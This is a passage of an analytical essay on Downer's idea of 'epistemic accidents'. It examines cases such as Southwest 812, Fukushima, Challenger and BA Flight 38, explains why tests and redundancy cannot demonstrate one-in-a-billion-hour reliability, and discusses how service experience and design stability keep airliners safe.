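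The airline could reasonably believe this, but Flight 812 was not an epistemic accident. It began with what the NTSB called "extremely poor manufacturing technique", which ordinary factory inspection should have caught. Boeing's belief about the new design may have been roughly right for properly drilled joints. When airlines inspected similar aircraft, they found a few small cracks on several, but no other case of extensive cracking or double-drilled holes.

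The NTSB attributed the rupture to the factory's work, not the airline's. The cracks started on a surface that nobody could see from inside or outside the aircraft. An electrical test could have found them, but nobody had thought the joint needed one so early. These findings do not support inadequate maintenance as the explanation, which was the view of Snorri Gudmundsson, an engineer Scientific American interviewed a few days after the rupture. He said that cracks become a problem only when maintenance is inadequate, and was surprised that Southwest had missed these at its last major overhaul.

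Engineers had learned something from Aloha. Three days after Flight 812, Boeing told airlines to inspect the joints, and the FAA made the inspections compulsory the next day. Aircraft with more than 35,000 flights had five days to comply. Before Aloha, the FAA had taken 17 years from the first reports of corrosion in the old joints to order anything, and its order left out most of them.

The inspections that followed Aloha had also caught similar damage in time. In a directive on the older aircraft, the FAA (2003) described cracks in a lap joint of a 737-300 that had made 52,400 flights. An electrical inspection found the cracks, which could soon have joined into one more than 10 inches long. The aircraft almost certainly had the older kind of joint, because reaching that total in the ten years after the redesign would have taken more than 14 flights a day.

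*Crackdown on Fatigue* (Werfelman, 2011) reports that the FAA discussed roughly a dozen cases of widespread fatigue damage since Aloha, and called many of the discoveries "fortuitous" because workers found the damage while painting the aircraft or inspecting something else. A firefighting Lockheed C-130A lost a wing in flight in 1994, and another lost a wing in 2002 because of similar cracks. The FAA's general rule on such damage took effect in January 2011, more than 22 years after Flight 243 and eleven weeks before Flight 812. Some operators had opposed the rule, and some commenters pointed out that Aloha was the last major US accident attributed to widespread fatigue damage.

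Engineers retained the specific lesson about old glued joints better than the more general one, that fatigue evidence from well-made structures may not apply to badly made ones. Boeing had tested the original 737 using a section with sound glue, and its expectation of 60,000 flights for the new joint did not apply to a joint with misplaced holes. The redesign also gave everyone a reason not to inspect the new joints early, much as the belief that the skin would flap open safely had for the old ones.

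Flight 812 provides some evidence in Boeing's favour. The tear crossed two straps and grew to nearly 60 inches, well beyond the 40 inches the original design allowed for, but the skin opened in a flap and the rest of the fuselage held.

### Fukushima and beliefs that go out of date

On 11 March 2011, three weeks before Flight 812, a magnitude 9 earthquake off north-eastern Japan sent a tsunami over the defences of the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant. The water disabled the backup power for the cooling systems, and three reactors melted down. Downer thinks there is a good case for calling this an epistemic accident "at least in part". The defences worked as designed, he argues, but they were designed for too small a tsunami because seismologists had underestimated the largest possible earthquake off that coast. Regulators could not discover the error by checking the defences, since their models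 relied on the same underestimate. In his view, no engineering analysis at the time of construction could have identified how the plant would fail.

When the Japanese government approved the first reactor at Fukushima in 1966, the plant's owner, Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), planned for a tsunami of about 3 metres. It based this height on waves that reached a nearby port after the 1960 earthquake in Chile. The main buildings stood about 10 metres above the sea, and the tsunami of 2011 reached about 14 or 15 metres. A few years of good measurements are a weak basis for estimating the worst wave in many centuries. But few seismologists in the 1960s expected a magnitude 9 earthquake there, so it was defensible to think one unlikely, even if the margin for error was small.

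Fukushima's design was much less defensible by 2011. A government panel warned in 2002 that a large tsunami-generating earthquake could occur anywhere along the Japan Trench, including off Fukushima. In 2008 TEPCO's own engineers used the panel's assumption to calculate a tsunami of up to 15.7 metres at the plant. Managers asked a professional society to study the method further and did not strengthen the defences in the meantime. Geologists had also been mapping sand left far inland by a great tsunami in 869. In a footnote, Downer accepts that the design may not have reflected the best seismology available by the time of the accident. He says that if operators should rebuild plants to keep up with contested science, the case for calling Fukushima an epistemic accident is "arguably diminished."

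In 2012 an independent commission of the Japanese parliament called the Fukushima accident man-made and said that TEPCO and its regulators should have foreseen and prevented it. James Acton and Mark Hibbs of the Carnegie Endowment argued that year in *Why Fukushima Was Preventable* that the plant could have survived if TEPCO had followed the best international practice, for example by moving emergency power supplies to higher ground or making their rooms watertight.

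Japanese courts have disagreed about whether the tsunami was foreseeable and whether better defences would have prevented the accident. In June 2022 the Supreme Court ruled that the state was not liable for failing to order better defences, because a sea wall built for the predicted tsunami would probably not have kept out the real one, which was larger and came from a different direction. One judge dissented, partly because the government could have required watertight buildings as well. A month later a Tokyo court ordered former TEPCO executives to pay the company about 13 trillion yen, but an appeal court overturned the order in 2025 because it did not think the executives had firm enough grounds to foresee such a tsunami. These rulings give Downer some support, though a court may excuse a person for not acting on an uncertain estimate when a careful engineering organisation would have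 done so.

The Onagawa nuclear plant was closer to the earthquake than Fukushima Daiichi and met a tsunami of about 13 metres, but its owner had built it almost 15 metres above the sea, and it shut down safely. The planners of its first reactor had expected a tsunami of only about 3 metres, close to TEPCO's estimate. They chose higher ground because some of them distrusted the estimate and knew about the tsunami of 869. So engineers working within a few years of TEPCO's, with much the same science, avoided a similar disaster without knowing how large the next earthquake would be.

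On this evidence, Fukushima might have been an epistemic accident if the tsunami had come in 1975, but by 2011 it was closer to a failure of foresight. Beliefs about a machine can become outdated while it is still in service, and a reactor may run for 40 years or more.

### Challenger and the doubts of the night before

The space shuttle *Challenger* broke apart on 28 January 1986, killing its crew of seven, after hot gas escaped through a joint in one of its booster rockets. Two rubber O-rings should have sealed the joint. Vaughan explained the decision to launch as the result of years in which engineers came to accept damage to the rings. Downer thinks the detail in her book also supports a rival interpretation, that the engineers could not have known in advance which departures from predicted performance were deviant, because complex machines normally depart from predictions in many small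 ways.

The two readings partly agree. Vaughan did not think that managers had knowingly gambled with the crew's lives, and she too described engineers interpreting ambiguous evidence. The readings differ over whether that evidence contained a signal that a better organisation would have recognised. In his 2010 paper, Downer was wary of any explanation that relies on ignored doubts, because engineers always have some unresolved disagreements and a rule that all of them be resolved before flight would ground every aircraft.

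The doubts about *Challenger* were unusually specific. The evening before the launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, recommended waiting until the temperature was at least 53°F, because cold rubber takes longer to form a seal. Their managers withdrew the recommendation after NASA officials challenged it, and the shuttle took off at 36°F.

The records of earlier flights supported the engineers better than they realised. That evening's discussion concentrated on flights with damaged rings, which had occurred on both warm and cool days. The presidential commission on the accident later included the flights without damage. All four launches at 63°F or below had damaged rings, compared with three of the 20 at 66°F or above. If temperature made no difference, the chance that the four coldest of 24 flights would all be among the seven with damage is

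C(7,4) / C(24,4) = 35 / 10,626

or about one in 300. This slightly exaggerates the strength of the evidence, because the commission chose the dividing line after seeing the data. But anyone at the meeting could have made the comparison with records that already existed.

The belief that the joint was safe in the cold therefore had weak support, and waiting for a warmer day would very probably have saved the crew. *Challenger* does not qualify as an epistemic accident on either count. Downer's reading better fits the earlier years, when damage to the rings was new and its meaning was unclear.

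The loss of a second shuttle, *Columbia*, in 2003 also supports Vaughan's explanation. If *Challenger* had resulted only from a mistake about O-rings, correcting the mistake should have been enough. Engineers redesigned the booster joint after 1986, but *Columbia* was lost because insulating foam from its fuel tank struck the wing, another kind of damage that NASA had come to accept. NASA's *Critical Issues in the History of Spaceflight* (2006) summarises Vaughan's view that a history of decisions by politicians, engineers and managers had twice combined to produce disaster. She accepts that nobody can prevent every accident.

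### A near miss with a soil bacterium

Downer uses the example of a modified soil bacterium, SDF20, that never caused an accident. He says neither the initial tests in sterile soil nor the other tests required by US law would have revealed the danger.

The size of the danger is uncertain. Elaine Ingham described it to a New Zealand royal commission in 2001, and a group of scientists published a rebuttal. She then withdrew her claim that the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had formally approved field trials, corrected a faulty citation and accepted that her fears went beyond what she had observed. Downer still finds the fears reasonable, because the natural form of the bacterium lives almost everywhere. However, the experiment by Ingham's group has the same problem of relevance as the sterile tests. Its wheat died in laboratory samples of sandy soil, which does not show that the bacterium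 would spread through farmland or outcompete its natural relatives.

Ingham's group found the problem by using living soil, which required no new science. The EPA could have done the same, so the case is a weak example of an unavoidable error. Downer also assumed without checking that the EPA later changed its tests, so the case is not yet evidence of lasting lessons.

### The Waterfall rail accident

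On 31 January 2003 a passenger train derailed on a curve near Waterfall, south of Sydney, and seven people died. McIntosh and Edkins write that the cause was not obvious at first. People speculated that somebody had put stones on the track, that the previous day's heat had buckled the rails, or that the train had surged out of control.

A public inquiry concluded that the driver had probably had a heart attack. The train had a "deadman" pedal, which should have applied the brakes once the driver stopped controlling it. The pedal had to stay in a middle position to keep the brakes off, and the weight of the unconscious driver's legs apparently held it there. The train reached about 117 kilometres per hour on a curve with a limit of 60. The guard had an emergency brake but did not use it.

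Kenny (2014), in *Blaming Deadmen*, applied Downer's idea to the accident and the inquiry. Public inquiries usually assume that an accident comes from a technical malfunction, an organisational failure or both. Kenny argues that they overlook a third kind of cause, the limits of what people knew, and so learn less than they could. The pedal is a good example because it worked as designed, but its designers had been wrong about how an unconscious person's legs would rest on it.

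The designers' assumption may have been reasonable when they made it, but the inquiry also heard that people within the railway had known for years that a heavy driver's legs could hold the pedal down. The railway could then have added a second device, such as one that stops the train unless the driver regularly presses a button. The accident therefore does not meet Downer's definition once the railway's later knowledge is considered, though Kenny may well be right that inquiries pay too little attention to mistaken assumptions. An inquiry would have had good grounds to blame the organisation for not acting on what its staff knew.

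### British Airways Flight 38, a better candidate

On 17 January 2008, British Airways Flight 38, a Boeing 777 arriving from Beijing, lost power in both engines about 720 feet above the ground, less than a minute from landing at London Heathrow. It came down about 330 metres short of the runway. All 152 people aboard survived, and one was seriously injured.

Jet fuel always contains a little water. In its 2010 final report, the UK's Air Accidents Investigation Branch (AAIB) concluded that ice had gradually built up inside the fuel pipes during the long, cold flight over Siberia, when the engines were using fuel slowly. When the engines needed more fuel during the approach, the faster flow broke the ice loose. The ice then collected on the face of each engine's heat exchanger, a bundle of narrow tubes in which hot oil warms the fuel, and restricted the flow of fuel to the engine.

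Engineers had known since at least the 1950s that ice could block a fuel system, and military aircraft often used an additive to prevent it. Certification rules for airliners required the system to keep working with a set amount of water in the fuel, cooled to the most critical condition for icing, so engineers had to know which condition that was. They had considered ice that travelled along with the fuel, but had not recognised that it could build up in the pipes and come loose all at once. The AAIB found that the heat exchanger complied with the rules and that the rules did not cover this danger because nobody had recognised it.

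The belief was therefore well supported, and no earlier incidents on the 777 had contradicted it. There was also no obvious warning that would have saved the flight. Investigators compared the flight with records of about 175,000 others and found none with the same combination of cold fuel, low flow in the cruise and high flow on the approach. Airlines could have used the military additive, but they had no particular reason to think they needed it.

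Later events also fit Downer's account. In November 2008 ice caused an engine of the same type to lose power on a Delta Air Lines 777 over Montana. The crew descended, following a procedure that Boeing had introduced after the Heathrow accident, and the engine recovered. Rolls-Royce redesigned the heat exchanger, and regulators made the new version compulsory.

The ice melted before anyone could examine it, so the AAIB had to infer the cause from flight data and laboratory tests, and it could not completely exclude a blockage elsewhere in the left engine's fuel supply. A further test was possible before every epistemic accident, so this case still qualifies even though someone who knew about ice in fuel could have asked whether it would stick to the pipes. Of the accidents considered here, this one comes closest to Downer's definition, and it supports the claim that such accidents are unavoidable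 much better than Flight 243 does.

### Can the category cover any accident?

Every accident involves something that somebody did not know, even if only that the accident was about to happen, so a critic could object that the category covers any accident. Downer's treatment of Fukushima and *Challenger* partly supports this objection, because in both cases he says little about evidence that people had before the disaster.

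Downer excludes the crashes of two Boeing 737 MAX airliners in 2018 and 2019, which he attributes to avoidable design shortcomings. In both, software repeatedly pushed the nose down because of false readings from one sensor. Boeing had assumed that pilots would recognise the fault and respond within about four seconds, and regulators accepted assumptions of this kind. But congressional investigators later found that, years before the crashes, one of Boeing's own test pilots had taken more than ten seconds to respond in a simulator and had judged the result catastrophic. Boeing therefore already had evidence that its assumption could fail, so the regulators' acceptance of such assumptions does not make the crashes epistemic accidents.

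Several kinds of evidence can place an accident outside the category:

- People responsible for the machine already had specific grounds to think the belief was false, as at Waterfall and in the 737 MAX programme.
- The existing data contradicted the belief, and an ordinary analysis would have shown this, as with *Challenger*'s O-rings.
- Engineers had already corrected the same mistake elsewhere, as in Downer's example of a disaster that repeats the sterile-soil error.
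- The failure came from work that did not follow the design, as with the misplaced rivet holes on Flight 812 or the door panel that blew off an Alaska Airlines 737 in 2024.

Deciding whether an accident was epistemic takes judgment, because large projects nearly always have someone who doubted an assumption, and after an accident that person looks prescient. A doubt should count more strongly against calling an accident epistemic if it identified the fault in advance, had evidence behind it and came with a practical remedy. The warnings about *Challenger* meet all three conditions. The warning at Fukushima is easier to discount if TEPCO's managers faced a single contested calculation, but watertight doors would have cost little compared with a reactor.

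Downer answers a similar complaint about normal accidents by calling them an "Ideal Kind", a category that can be useful even when analysts disagree about whether a particular accident belongs to it. This answer also works for epistemic accidents if the category is used only to direct attention to mistaken assumptions, but it does not support claims about how common such accidents are. In 2024 Downer wrote that when a jetliner fails because of its manufacturer, the failure is "almost always" a "rational accident", his newer name for much the same idea. Flight 812 and the two 737 MAX crashes are exceptions, and by his own account so is the Alaska Airlines door panel failure. With four exceptions among the few recent failures of this kind, "almost always" is difficult to defend without a count of the rest.

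## Why tests and redundancy cannot prove one failure in a billion hours

Downer's reasoning also applies to machines that have never failed. Before an airliner carries passengers, its maker must convince a regulator that faults in the aircraft will almost never cause a crash. The maker bases that claim on tests and calculations. If these depend on a well-founded but false assumption, the claim may be wrong even if no accident follows.

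Downer examined such claims in *When Failure is an Option* (2009), a paper on redundancy, the use of backup parts, published a year before he introduced the epistemic accident. In *The Aviation Paradox*, he connected redundancy with epistemic accidents and concluded that nobody should be able to deduce from tests and models that a new airliner or reactor is as reliable as regulators require.

### Where the billion hours come from

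The FAA wants any failure that would prevent an airliner from flying on and landing safely to be so unlikely that nobody expects one in the working life of all the aircraft of that type. The aircraft of a modern type make between 100 million and a billion flights in total, averaging about 90 minutes each, so the failure rate must be no worse than about one in a billion hours (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024, *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases*). Reliability at this level is called ultra-high.

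Littlewood and Strigini (1993) estimate in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* that if a system only just met the standard of one failure in a billion hours, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a one in ten chance of at least one catastrophic failure over 30 years. They thought the requirement reasonable because an aircraft has many such systems.

A billion hours is about 114,000 years. An army can learn how reliable its rifles are by counting their failures in use, but an aviation regulator needs to know how reliable an aircraft is before it enters service.

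### What a test without failures can establish

Suppose that a system fails at a constant average rate of λ per hour. Its chance of running for T hours without a failure is e^(−λT). If it does run that long, engineers can reject, with 95 per cent confidence, any failure rate that would have given it less than a 5 per cent chance of doing so. The highest rate they cannot reject is given by

e^(−λT) = 0.05, so λ = 2.996/T, or about 3/T

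| Testing without a failure | Total hours | 95% upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| One copy for a year | 8,760 | 1 in 2,900 hours |
| Ten copies for a year | 87,600 | 1 in 29,000 hours |
| 1,000 copies for ten years | 87.6 million | 1 in 29 million hours |
| One copy for 114,000 years | 1 billion | 1 in 333 million hours |
| One copy for 342,000 years | 3 billion | 1 in 1 billion hours |

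A test with no failures gives an upper bound on the failure rate, not an estimate of it. A design that fails once in a million hours has a 99 per cent chance of passing a 10,000-hour test, and one that fails once in a trillion hours is almost certain to pass. If a design passes, engineers cannot tell from the result which of these two failure rates it has.

Littlewood and Strigini used Bayesian statistics, in which a probability expresses a degree of belief that changes with the evidence. If someone starts with no information about a system and then sees it run for t₀ hours without failure, the probability they should give it of surviving another t hours is t₀/(t₀ + t). The system therefore has an even chance of running for another t₀ hours. After a 10,000-hour test without failure, its chance of lasting another billion hours is about one in 100,000. Anyone who had studied an airliner's design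 would be more confident than this, but because of what they knew about the design, not because of the test.

*The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, NASA, 1993) considers whether engineers could save time by fixing software as they test it and extrapolating the improvement. In an earlier experiment, the chance that a program would fail on a given input fell from 98 per cent to under 0.1 per cent after testers removed six bugs. If the trend continued, the program would be reliable enough once they had removed 23. But finding the 23rd bug alone would take about 340,000 years at ten inputs a second. Testers find the common bugs early, and the remaining ones take longer and longer to appear. Littlewood and Strigini cite data from several large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once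 in 5,000 years of running.

Systems that rarely receive inputs are an exception. Butler and Finelli calculated that engineers could demonstrate ultra-high reliability in about 16 months if a system received only one input a day and each input took a tenth of a second to test. A flight control system receives ten or more inputs a second, so engineers cannot speed up its testing in this way.

Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, accept that faster computers now let engineers simulate far longer tests, but the main doubt is then whether the simulation and the method of checking its results are correct, which is the problem of relevance again. They also complain that other authors credited them with a fixed limit, such as one failure in 10,000 demands, when they had argued only that the limit depends on the system and the evidence available.

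### Multiplying small probabilities

In 1956, the mathematician John von Neumann proposed using redundancy to make a computer more reliable than its parts. Several identical machines would process the same information, and the majority result would count as correct. According to Downer, engineers soon realised that redundancy also let them calculate levels of reliability that no laboratory test could demonstrate.

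If each of two channels has a 0.0001 chance of failing on a flight, and the failures are independent, the chance of losing both is

0.0001 × 0.0001 = 0.00000001

About 30,000 trials without a failure would support the figure for one channel at 95 per cent confidence. Testing the pair directly would take 300 million such trials.

Downer's criticism of this multiplication applies mainly to hardware. In 2017 he described the combination of testing and multiplication as the logical core of all formal reliability assessments of critical systems, but the aviation industry's software standard sets no numerical target for software errors. Its drafters had found no method that gave trustworthy figures, so the standard prescribes good practice instead, and nobody has shown how much reliability that delivers. Littlewood and Strigini objected that the industry required a very low failure rate but accepted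 a different kind of evidence that was insufficient to show it.

The multiplication is valid only if the failure of one channel does not make the failure of the other more likely. Suppose instead that 1 per cent of each channel's failures have a cause that disables both:

- The chance of a shared failure is 0.01 × 0.0001 = 0.000001.
- The chance that both channels fail separately is (0.99 × 0.0001)², or just under 0.00000001.

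The total is about 0.00000101, roughly a hundred times the independent figure. A third channel would hardly help if the shared cause disabled it too.

Downer gives several examples of shared causes. In June 1982 all four engines of a British Airways 747 stopped over the Indian Ocean after it flew into volcanic ash, and restarted once it had descended out of the cloud. The industry had thought such a failure so improbable that it taught pilots to treat signs of it as an instrument fault. In 1996 the first Ariane 5 rocket was lost because its identical main and backup guidance computers both shut down when the software produced a number that was too large. On a Lockheed L-1011, the same maintenance staff refitted the oil lines of all three engines without the seals that prevent leaks. Airlines that fly twin-engined aircraft across wide oceans must now have different people do the same maintenance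 job on each engine.

### Failures that spread

A backup can also introduce new dangers. In July 1989 the tail engine of a United Airlines DC-10 exploded, and the fragments cut all three of the aircraft's hydraulic systems. The industry had thought it impossible to lose all three.

Downer imagines an aircraft whose engines each have a one in ten chance of failing on a flight. One in ten of those failures is an explosion that destroys the aircraft. If none explodes, the aircraft can fly on a single engine. With n engines, the chance of at least one explosion is 1 − 0.99^n, and the chance that all of them fail without exploding is 0.09^n. The total risk is about 2.8 per cent with two engines and 3.9 per cent with four, so the extra engines make the aircraft more dangerous. Boeing used similar reasoning, with very different probabilities, to argue that its 777 was safer with two engines.

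Redundant systems also need a device or a person to detect a failure and switch to the backup. If a device does this and has its own backup, something else has to choose between the two, so engineers must eventually rely on a single device. They cannot prove by testing that this device is reliable enough. If a pilot makes the switch instead, the regulator assesses the pilot separately from the aircraft. Downer notes that this separation can make the aircraft's reliability easier to prove without making anyone safer.

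### Why independence is hard to test

Engineers try to make channels fail independently by designing them differently, a practice called design diversity. In the best-known experiment, Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs. Butler and Finelli report that different versions failed on the same input much more often than if their failures had been independent.

This can happen even if the programming teams never communicate, because some inputs are harder than others. Suppose that 1 per cent of inputs are hard, and that each of two versions fails on 1 per cent of the hard inputs and on none of the easy ones. Each version then fails on 0.0001 of all inputs. Even if the versions fail independently on the hard inputs, both fail together on 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.000001 of all inputs. That is a hundred times the rate found by multiplying their overall failure rates,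 0.0001 × 0.0001 = 0.00000001.

Engineers could try to measure how often two channels fail together, but they would again need an impractically long test. Butler and Finelli imagine versions that each fail once in 100,000 hours. If the versions failed independently, they would fail together about once in ten billion hours. If they actually failed together once in ten million hours, there would still be about a 92 per cent chance of seeing no joint failure in a 100-year test. The engineers might then conclude that the versions were independent and overestimate the system's reliability about a thousandfold. No practical experiment can confirm independence in software that almost never fails, although experiments can refute it in software that fails fairly often.

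Butler and Finelli thought it reasonable to assume that physical faults in well-shielded, electrically separate processors are independent, although nobody can prove it. They rejected the same assumption for design errors, which include the mistaken beliefs behind epistemic accidents. Downer agrees that redundancy is a useful engineering tool and that diverse designs appear in experiments to be safer than identical ones. But he objects to treating the calculated benefit as proven.

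### The chance that the safety argument is wrong

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, give a general formula for the problem. They were writing about the fear that particle colliders might destroy the Earth, but the formula applies to any claim that a catastrophe is extremely unlikely. If X is the catastrophe and A means that the argument for its improbability is sound, then

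P(X) = P(X given A) × P(A) + P(X given not A) × P(not A)

A safety report provides only P(X given A), the chance of catastrophe if its own argument is sound. Suppose the report puts this at one in a billion. Suppose also that there is a one in 1,000 chance that the argument is flawed, and a one in 10,000 chance of catastrophe if it is:

P(X) = 0.000000001 × 0.999 + 0.0001 × 0.001 ≈ 0.000000101

The total risk is about one in ten million, a hundred times the reported risk. If the reported risk were one in a trillion, the total would still be about the same.

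The result depends heavily on two numbers that are hard to estimate. Ord and colleagues based their estimate of how often arguments are flawed partly on a study of retractions in medical journals. It suggested that journals would retract between 0.1 and 1 per cent of papers if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. This is a rough guide to aviation. Engineers and regulators check an airliner's safety case much more carefully than most papers are checked, but the case is also much longer and has more places for a mistake.

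Ord and colleagues argue that an unknown flaw in a report is more likely to mean that the true risk is higher than claimed, not lower, because when the claimed probability is already tiny, almost any other value will be higher. They recommend supporting the same conclusion with a second, independent argument, which reduces the chance that both are wrong.

Reliability engineers have reached much the same view. In *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt*, Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2024) consider an assessor who is 99 per cent confident that the chance of an accident per flight is at most one in a billion, and certain that it is at most one in 1,000. The assessor can justify claiming only that the chance is at most about one in 100,000.

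Strigini's talk *Undependable dependability claims, and the regulators' plight* (2025) explained why regulators are right to value backup arguments that seem unnecessary. Suppose that 90 per cent of new airliner types have an accident risk of at most one in ten million per flight, but the rest have a risk of one in 100. A passenger who knows nothing else about a new type faces a risk of up to about one in 1,000. If a separate argument guaranteed that even the bad types were no worse than one in 10,000, the passenger's risk would fall to about one in 100,000. The numbers are illustrative, but they show why a modest claim with strong support can add more to safety assurance than making the main claim ten times stricter.

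A machine may be safe even if these calculations show that a claim about its safety is unproven. Bishop (2013), in *Does Software have to be Ultra Reliable in Safety Critical Systems?*, assumed that testing could show only that a system has no more than one dangerous failure in 10,000 hours. If every airliner had 100 critical systems that failed this often, there would be about 500,000 fatal accidents a year. The actual number of airliner accidents from all causes was about 40.

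### What prior evidence can add

Reliability engineers mainly reply that nobody certifies an aircraft on test results alone. Bloomfield and Rushby start with the confidence that engineers gain from careful design, review and mathematical proof. Suppose the engineers are 95 per cent sure that a piece of software contains no critical faults. If it then runs for n hours without failing, conservative Bayesian inference allows them to expect about another 10n hours without a critical failure. This method assumes the least favourable prior beliefs that fit what the assessor is willing to state.

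Regulators also do not need assurance for a fleet's whole life on the first day. Flight tests may justify flying a few aircraft for the first few months, and that experience can then justify flying more aircraft for longer. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest 10,000 hours of initial testing might be enough. In the slides *Indefeasible Assurance*, Rushby calls this process a "rational reconstruction" of how aircraft software certification works and credits it to Strigini and Povyakalo.

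A system that just meets the billion-hour standard has about a 10 per cent chance of a catastrophic failure during the life of a large fleet. Engineers who are 95 per cent sure that a system has no critical faults can therefore accept it without the 114,000 years of testing needed to measure such a small failure rate. But if an aircraft has 100 systems accepted this way and the engineers' confidence is well judged, about five of them will contain a critical fault.

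It is harder for engineers to justify being 95 per cent sure. Bloomfield and Rushby require a near-complete understanding of how the system works and what could go wrong. Littlewood and Strigini considered using a development method's past record instead. For someone who starts with no other information, n successes in n projects give a probability of (n + 1)/(n + 2) that the next will succeed. Reaching 95 per cent would take 18 successes in a row, and the new project would have to resemble the old ones. If a success means an ultra-reliable product, engineers would also need many years of service experience to know that they had one. The Bayesian reply requires engineers to make their prior evidence explicit, but that evidence can contain the same kind of mistake that Downer describes.

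Safe operation gradually reduces the doubt. In an example from Bishop and colleagues, an assessor is 80 per cent sure that a system fails no more than once in 100,000 uses. After 1,000 uses without an accident, the assessor can justify an upper bound of about one in 10,000 on the chance that the next use fails. The most worrying possibility is a failure rate of about one in 1,000, because a much higher rate would probably have caused an accident already and a much lower one would be less dangerous.

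Some evidence adds less than it seems to. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) considers an assessor who isn't sure that the tests are independent. As the system keeps passing, the assessor's conservative confidence can peak and then fall towards zero, because tests that largely repeat one another could also produce a long run of passes. Experience in one setting may also be of limited use in another. In a self-driving vehicle example from *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026), 1,000 failure-free scenarios in an old setting raise confidence in a new one from about 84 to 90 per cent, but more evidence from the old setting then adds little.

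Bishop proposes relying on engineers to fix faults after an aircraft enters service. In his example, a fleet's software has one dangerous fault, engineers have a one in ten chance of fixing it after each failure, and one failure in 1,000 causes an accident. If the fleet is grounded during each attempt, they can expect ten failures and 0.01 accidents before they fix the fault. If the fleet keeps flying and each attempt takes three months, the average over five years of sales is about 1.3 accidents per billion hours. The risk at the start could be as high as one accident in ten million hours, so the earliest passengers would face a much higher risk than the average. Bishop acknowledges that regulators do not currently accept such arguments.

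Engineers can also design the wider system so that it does not depend on one ultra-reliable part. Littlewood and Strigini cite British nuclear industry guidelines under which nobody could assume that safety-critical software would fail less often than once in 10,000 demands, so a plant had to have separate safety mechanisms. Yet they report that by 2011 the protection system of a proposed British reactor had to fail no more than once in a billion demands, compared with once in ten million for the Sizewell B reactor 20 years earlier.

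## Why airliners are safe all the same, and what that implies for other machines

Airliners have proved about as reliable as their makers predicted, although no test or calculation could have justified the predictions. Downer named this puzzle in *The Aviation Paradox* and built his book *Rational Accidents* (2024) around it. Flying has become much safer since 1929, when airlines had 51 fatal accidents, about one for every million miles flown. In a review of Carl Macrae's *Close Calls*, Downer wrote that the same rate today would mean more than 7,000 fatal crashes a year. By 1998, according to an estimate Downer cites from Barnett and Wang, someone who took a random flight every day would have needed 19,000 years to reach an even chance of dying in a crash, a risk of about one in ten million per flight.

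At a forum on nuclear energy, Downer heard a manager involved in Chinese infrastructure argue that the engineering and management practices that had made flying safe could do the same for reactors. Downer thinks this misunderstands how flying became safe. In his view, aviation regulators present their assessments as predictions from tests and calculations, but they actually rely on decades of experience with airliners of nearly the same design.

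### Learning from failures without changing the design

He attributes the safety of airliners partly to service experience and recursive practice. Service experience, the record of how a design has performed in real use, exposes errors that tests missed. Airlines buy thousands of aircraft of a popular type and often fly them for 20 hours a day, so even rare weaknesses eventually appear. Recursive practice, Edward Constant's term for investigating a design's failures and improving it step by step, corrects those errors. Investigators have spent years searching the ocean floor for wreckage, and Boeing collects the lessons of service in a volume called *Design Objectives and Criteria*, which its engineers consult when they plan a new airliner.

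Design stability, the industry's practice of changing its designs only slowly, keeps the lessons of past failures useful. These lessons are often very specific, such as how metal fatigues around a certain arrangement of rivets in damp, salty air. If the next aircraft had a different structure, much of that knowledge would no longer apply. Downer argues that manufacturers have been refining one basic airframe for almost seventy years.

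Predicting reliability requires less than achieving it. Suppose an old design crashes once in 100,000 flights and its maker never fixes anything. A regulator could still predict about ten crashes in the next million flights of a close copy, because the prediction requires only service experience and design stability. Lowering the crash rate takes recursive practice.

According to Downer, the FAA looks at how earlier systems performed, judges that the proposed changes will do no harm, and assumes that the new aircraft will be about as reliable as the old one. Keeping designs stable therefore reduces how much engineers must take on trust, but judging the changes still depends on tests and models. Even a small chance that the changes have introduced a flaw can outweigh the risk known from experience, and Downer accepts that modest changes sometimes prove fatal.

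Service experience is also less conclusive about individual systems than about whole aircraft. Downer credits the Boeing 737 with about 232 million flights between 1976 and 2003. (This is probably too high, because roughly the whole 737 fleet would have had to fly as often as Aloha's aircraft did.) At 90 minutes each, those flights would total 348 million hours. If one particular system never failed catastrophically in that time, engineers could say with 95 per cent confidence only that it fails less than once in 116 million hours. If the aircraft had 100 critical systems, engineers could pool about 35 billion hours of experience. That is enough to test whether the average system meets the billion-hour standard, although a good average could still hide one unusually weak system.

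### Fly-by-wire controls and composite materials

Downer uses two major innovations of recent decades, fly-by-wire controls and composite materials, to show how slowly the industry changes. Fly-by-wire replaces the mechanical links between the pilot and the control surfaces with electrical signals, and composites replace aluminium. Both save weight and therefore fuel, so manufacturers had good reason to adopt them quickly, but they waited until military aircraft had used the technology for decades. Air forces accept more risk in return for better performance, and Downer describes them as running an unofficial test programme for civil aviation.

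He also writes that military aircraft are orders of magnitude less reliable than airliners. The military record can reveal serious weaknesses in a new technology, but it can't show that the technology is safe enough for airline passengers.

Composites spread slowly at first. According to *Greener Aviation Take-off (Delayed)* (Spinardi and Slayton, 2015), manufacturers began using carbon fibre for parts such as rudders and spoilers in the early 1980s. In 1981 one production engineer predicted that aircraft would be more than half composite by the end of the 1990s, but at the turn of the millennium no airliner was more than a fifth carbon fibre. Boeing then made a much larger change with the 787, which entered service in 2011. It was designed to be 50 per cent composite, compared with 12 per cent for the 777, according to MIT Technology Review. It was also the first airliner with an all-composite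 fuselage tube.

Many aviation engineers considered the move to composites radical, according to Downer's account of *Radical innovation in scaling up* (Slayton and Spinardi, 2016). Downer replies that the engineers' opinion should not decide how innovative a technology is, and that their reaction shows how conservative the industry is. Vincent Weldon, a former Boeing engineer, warned the FAA in 2007 that there was "far less proven knowledge" about composite structures than about aluminium ones. (Boeing said it had dismissed him for threatening and racist comments.) The investigative arm of the US Congress agreed in 2011 that experience was limited, but cited experts who thought the use of composites was "not revolutionary" because military and smaller civil aircraft had used them before.

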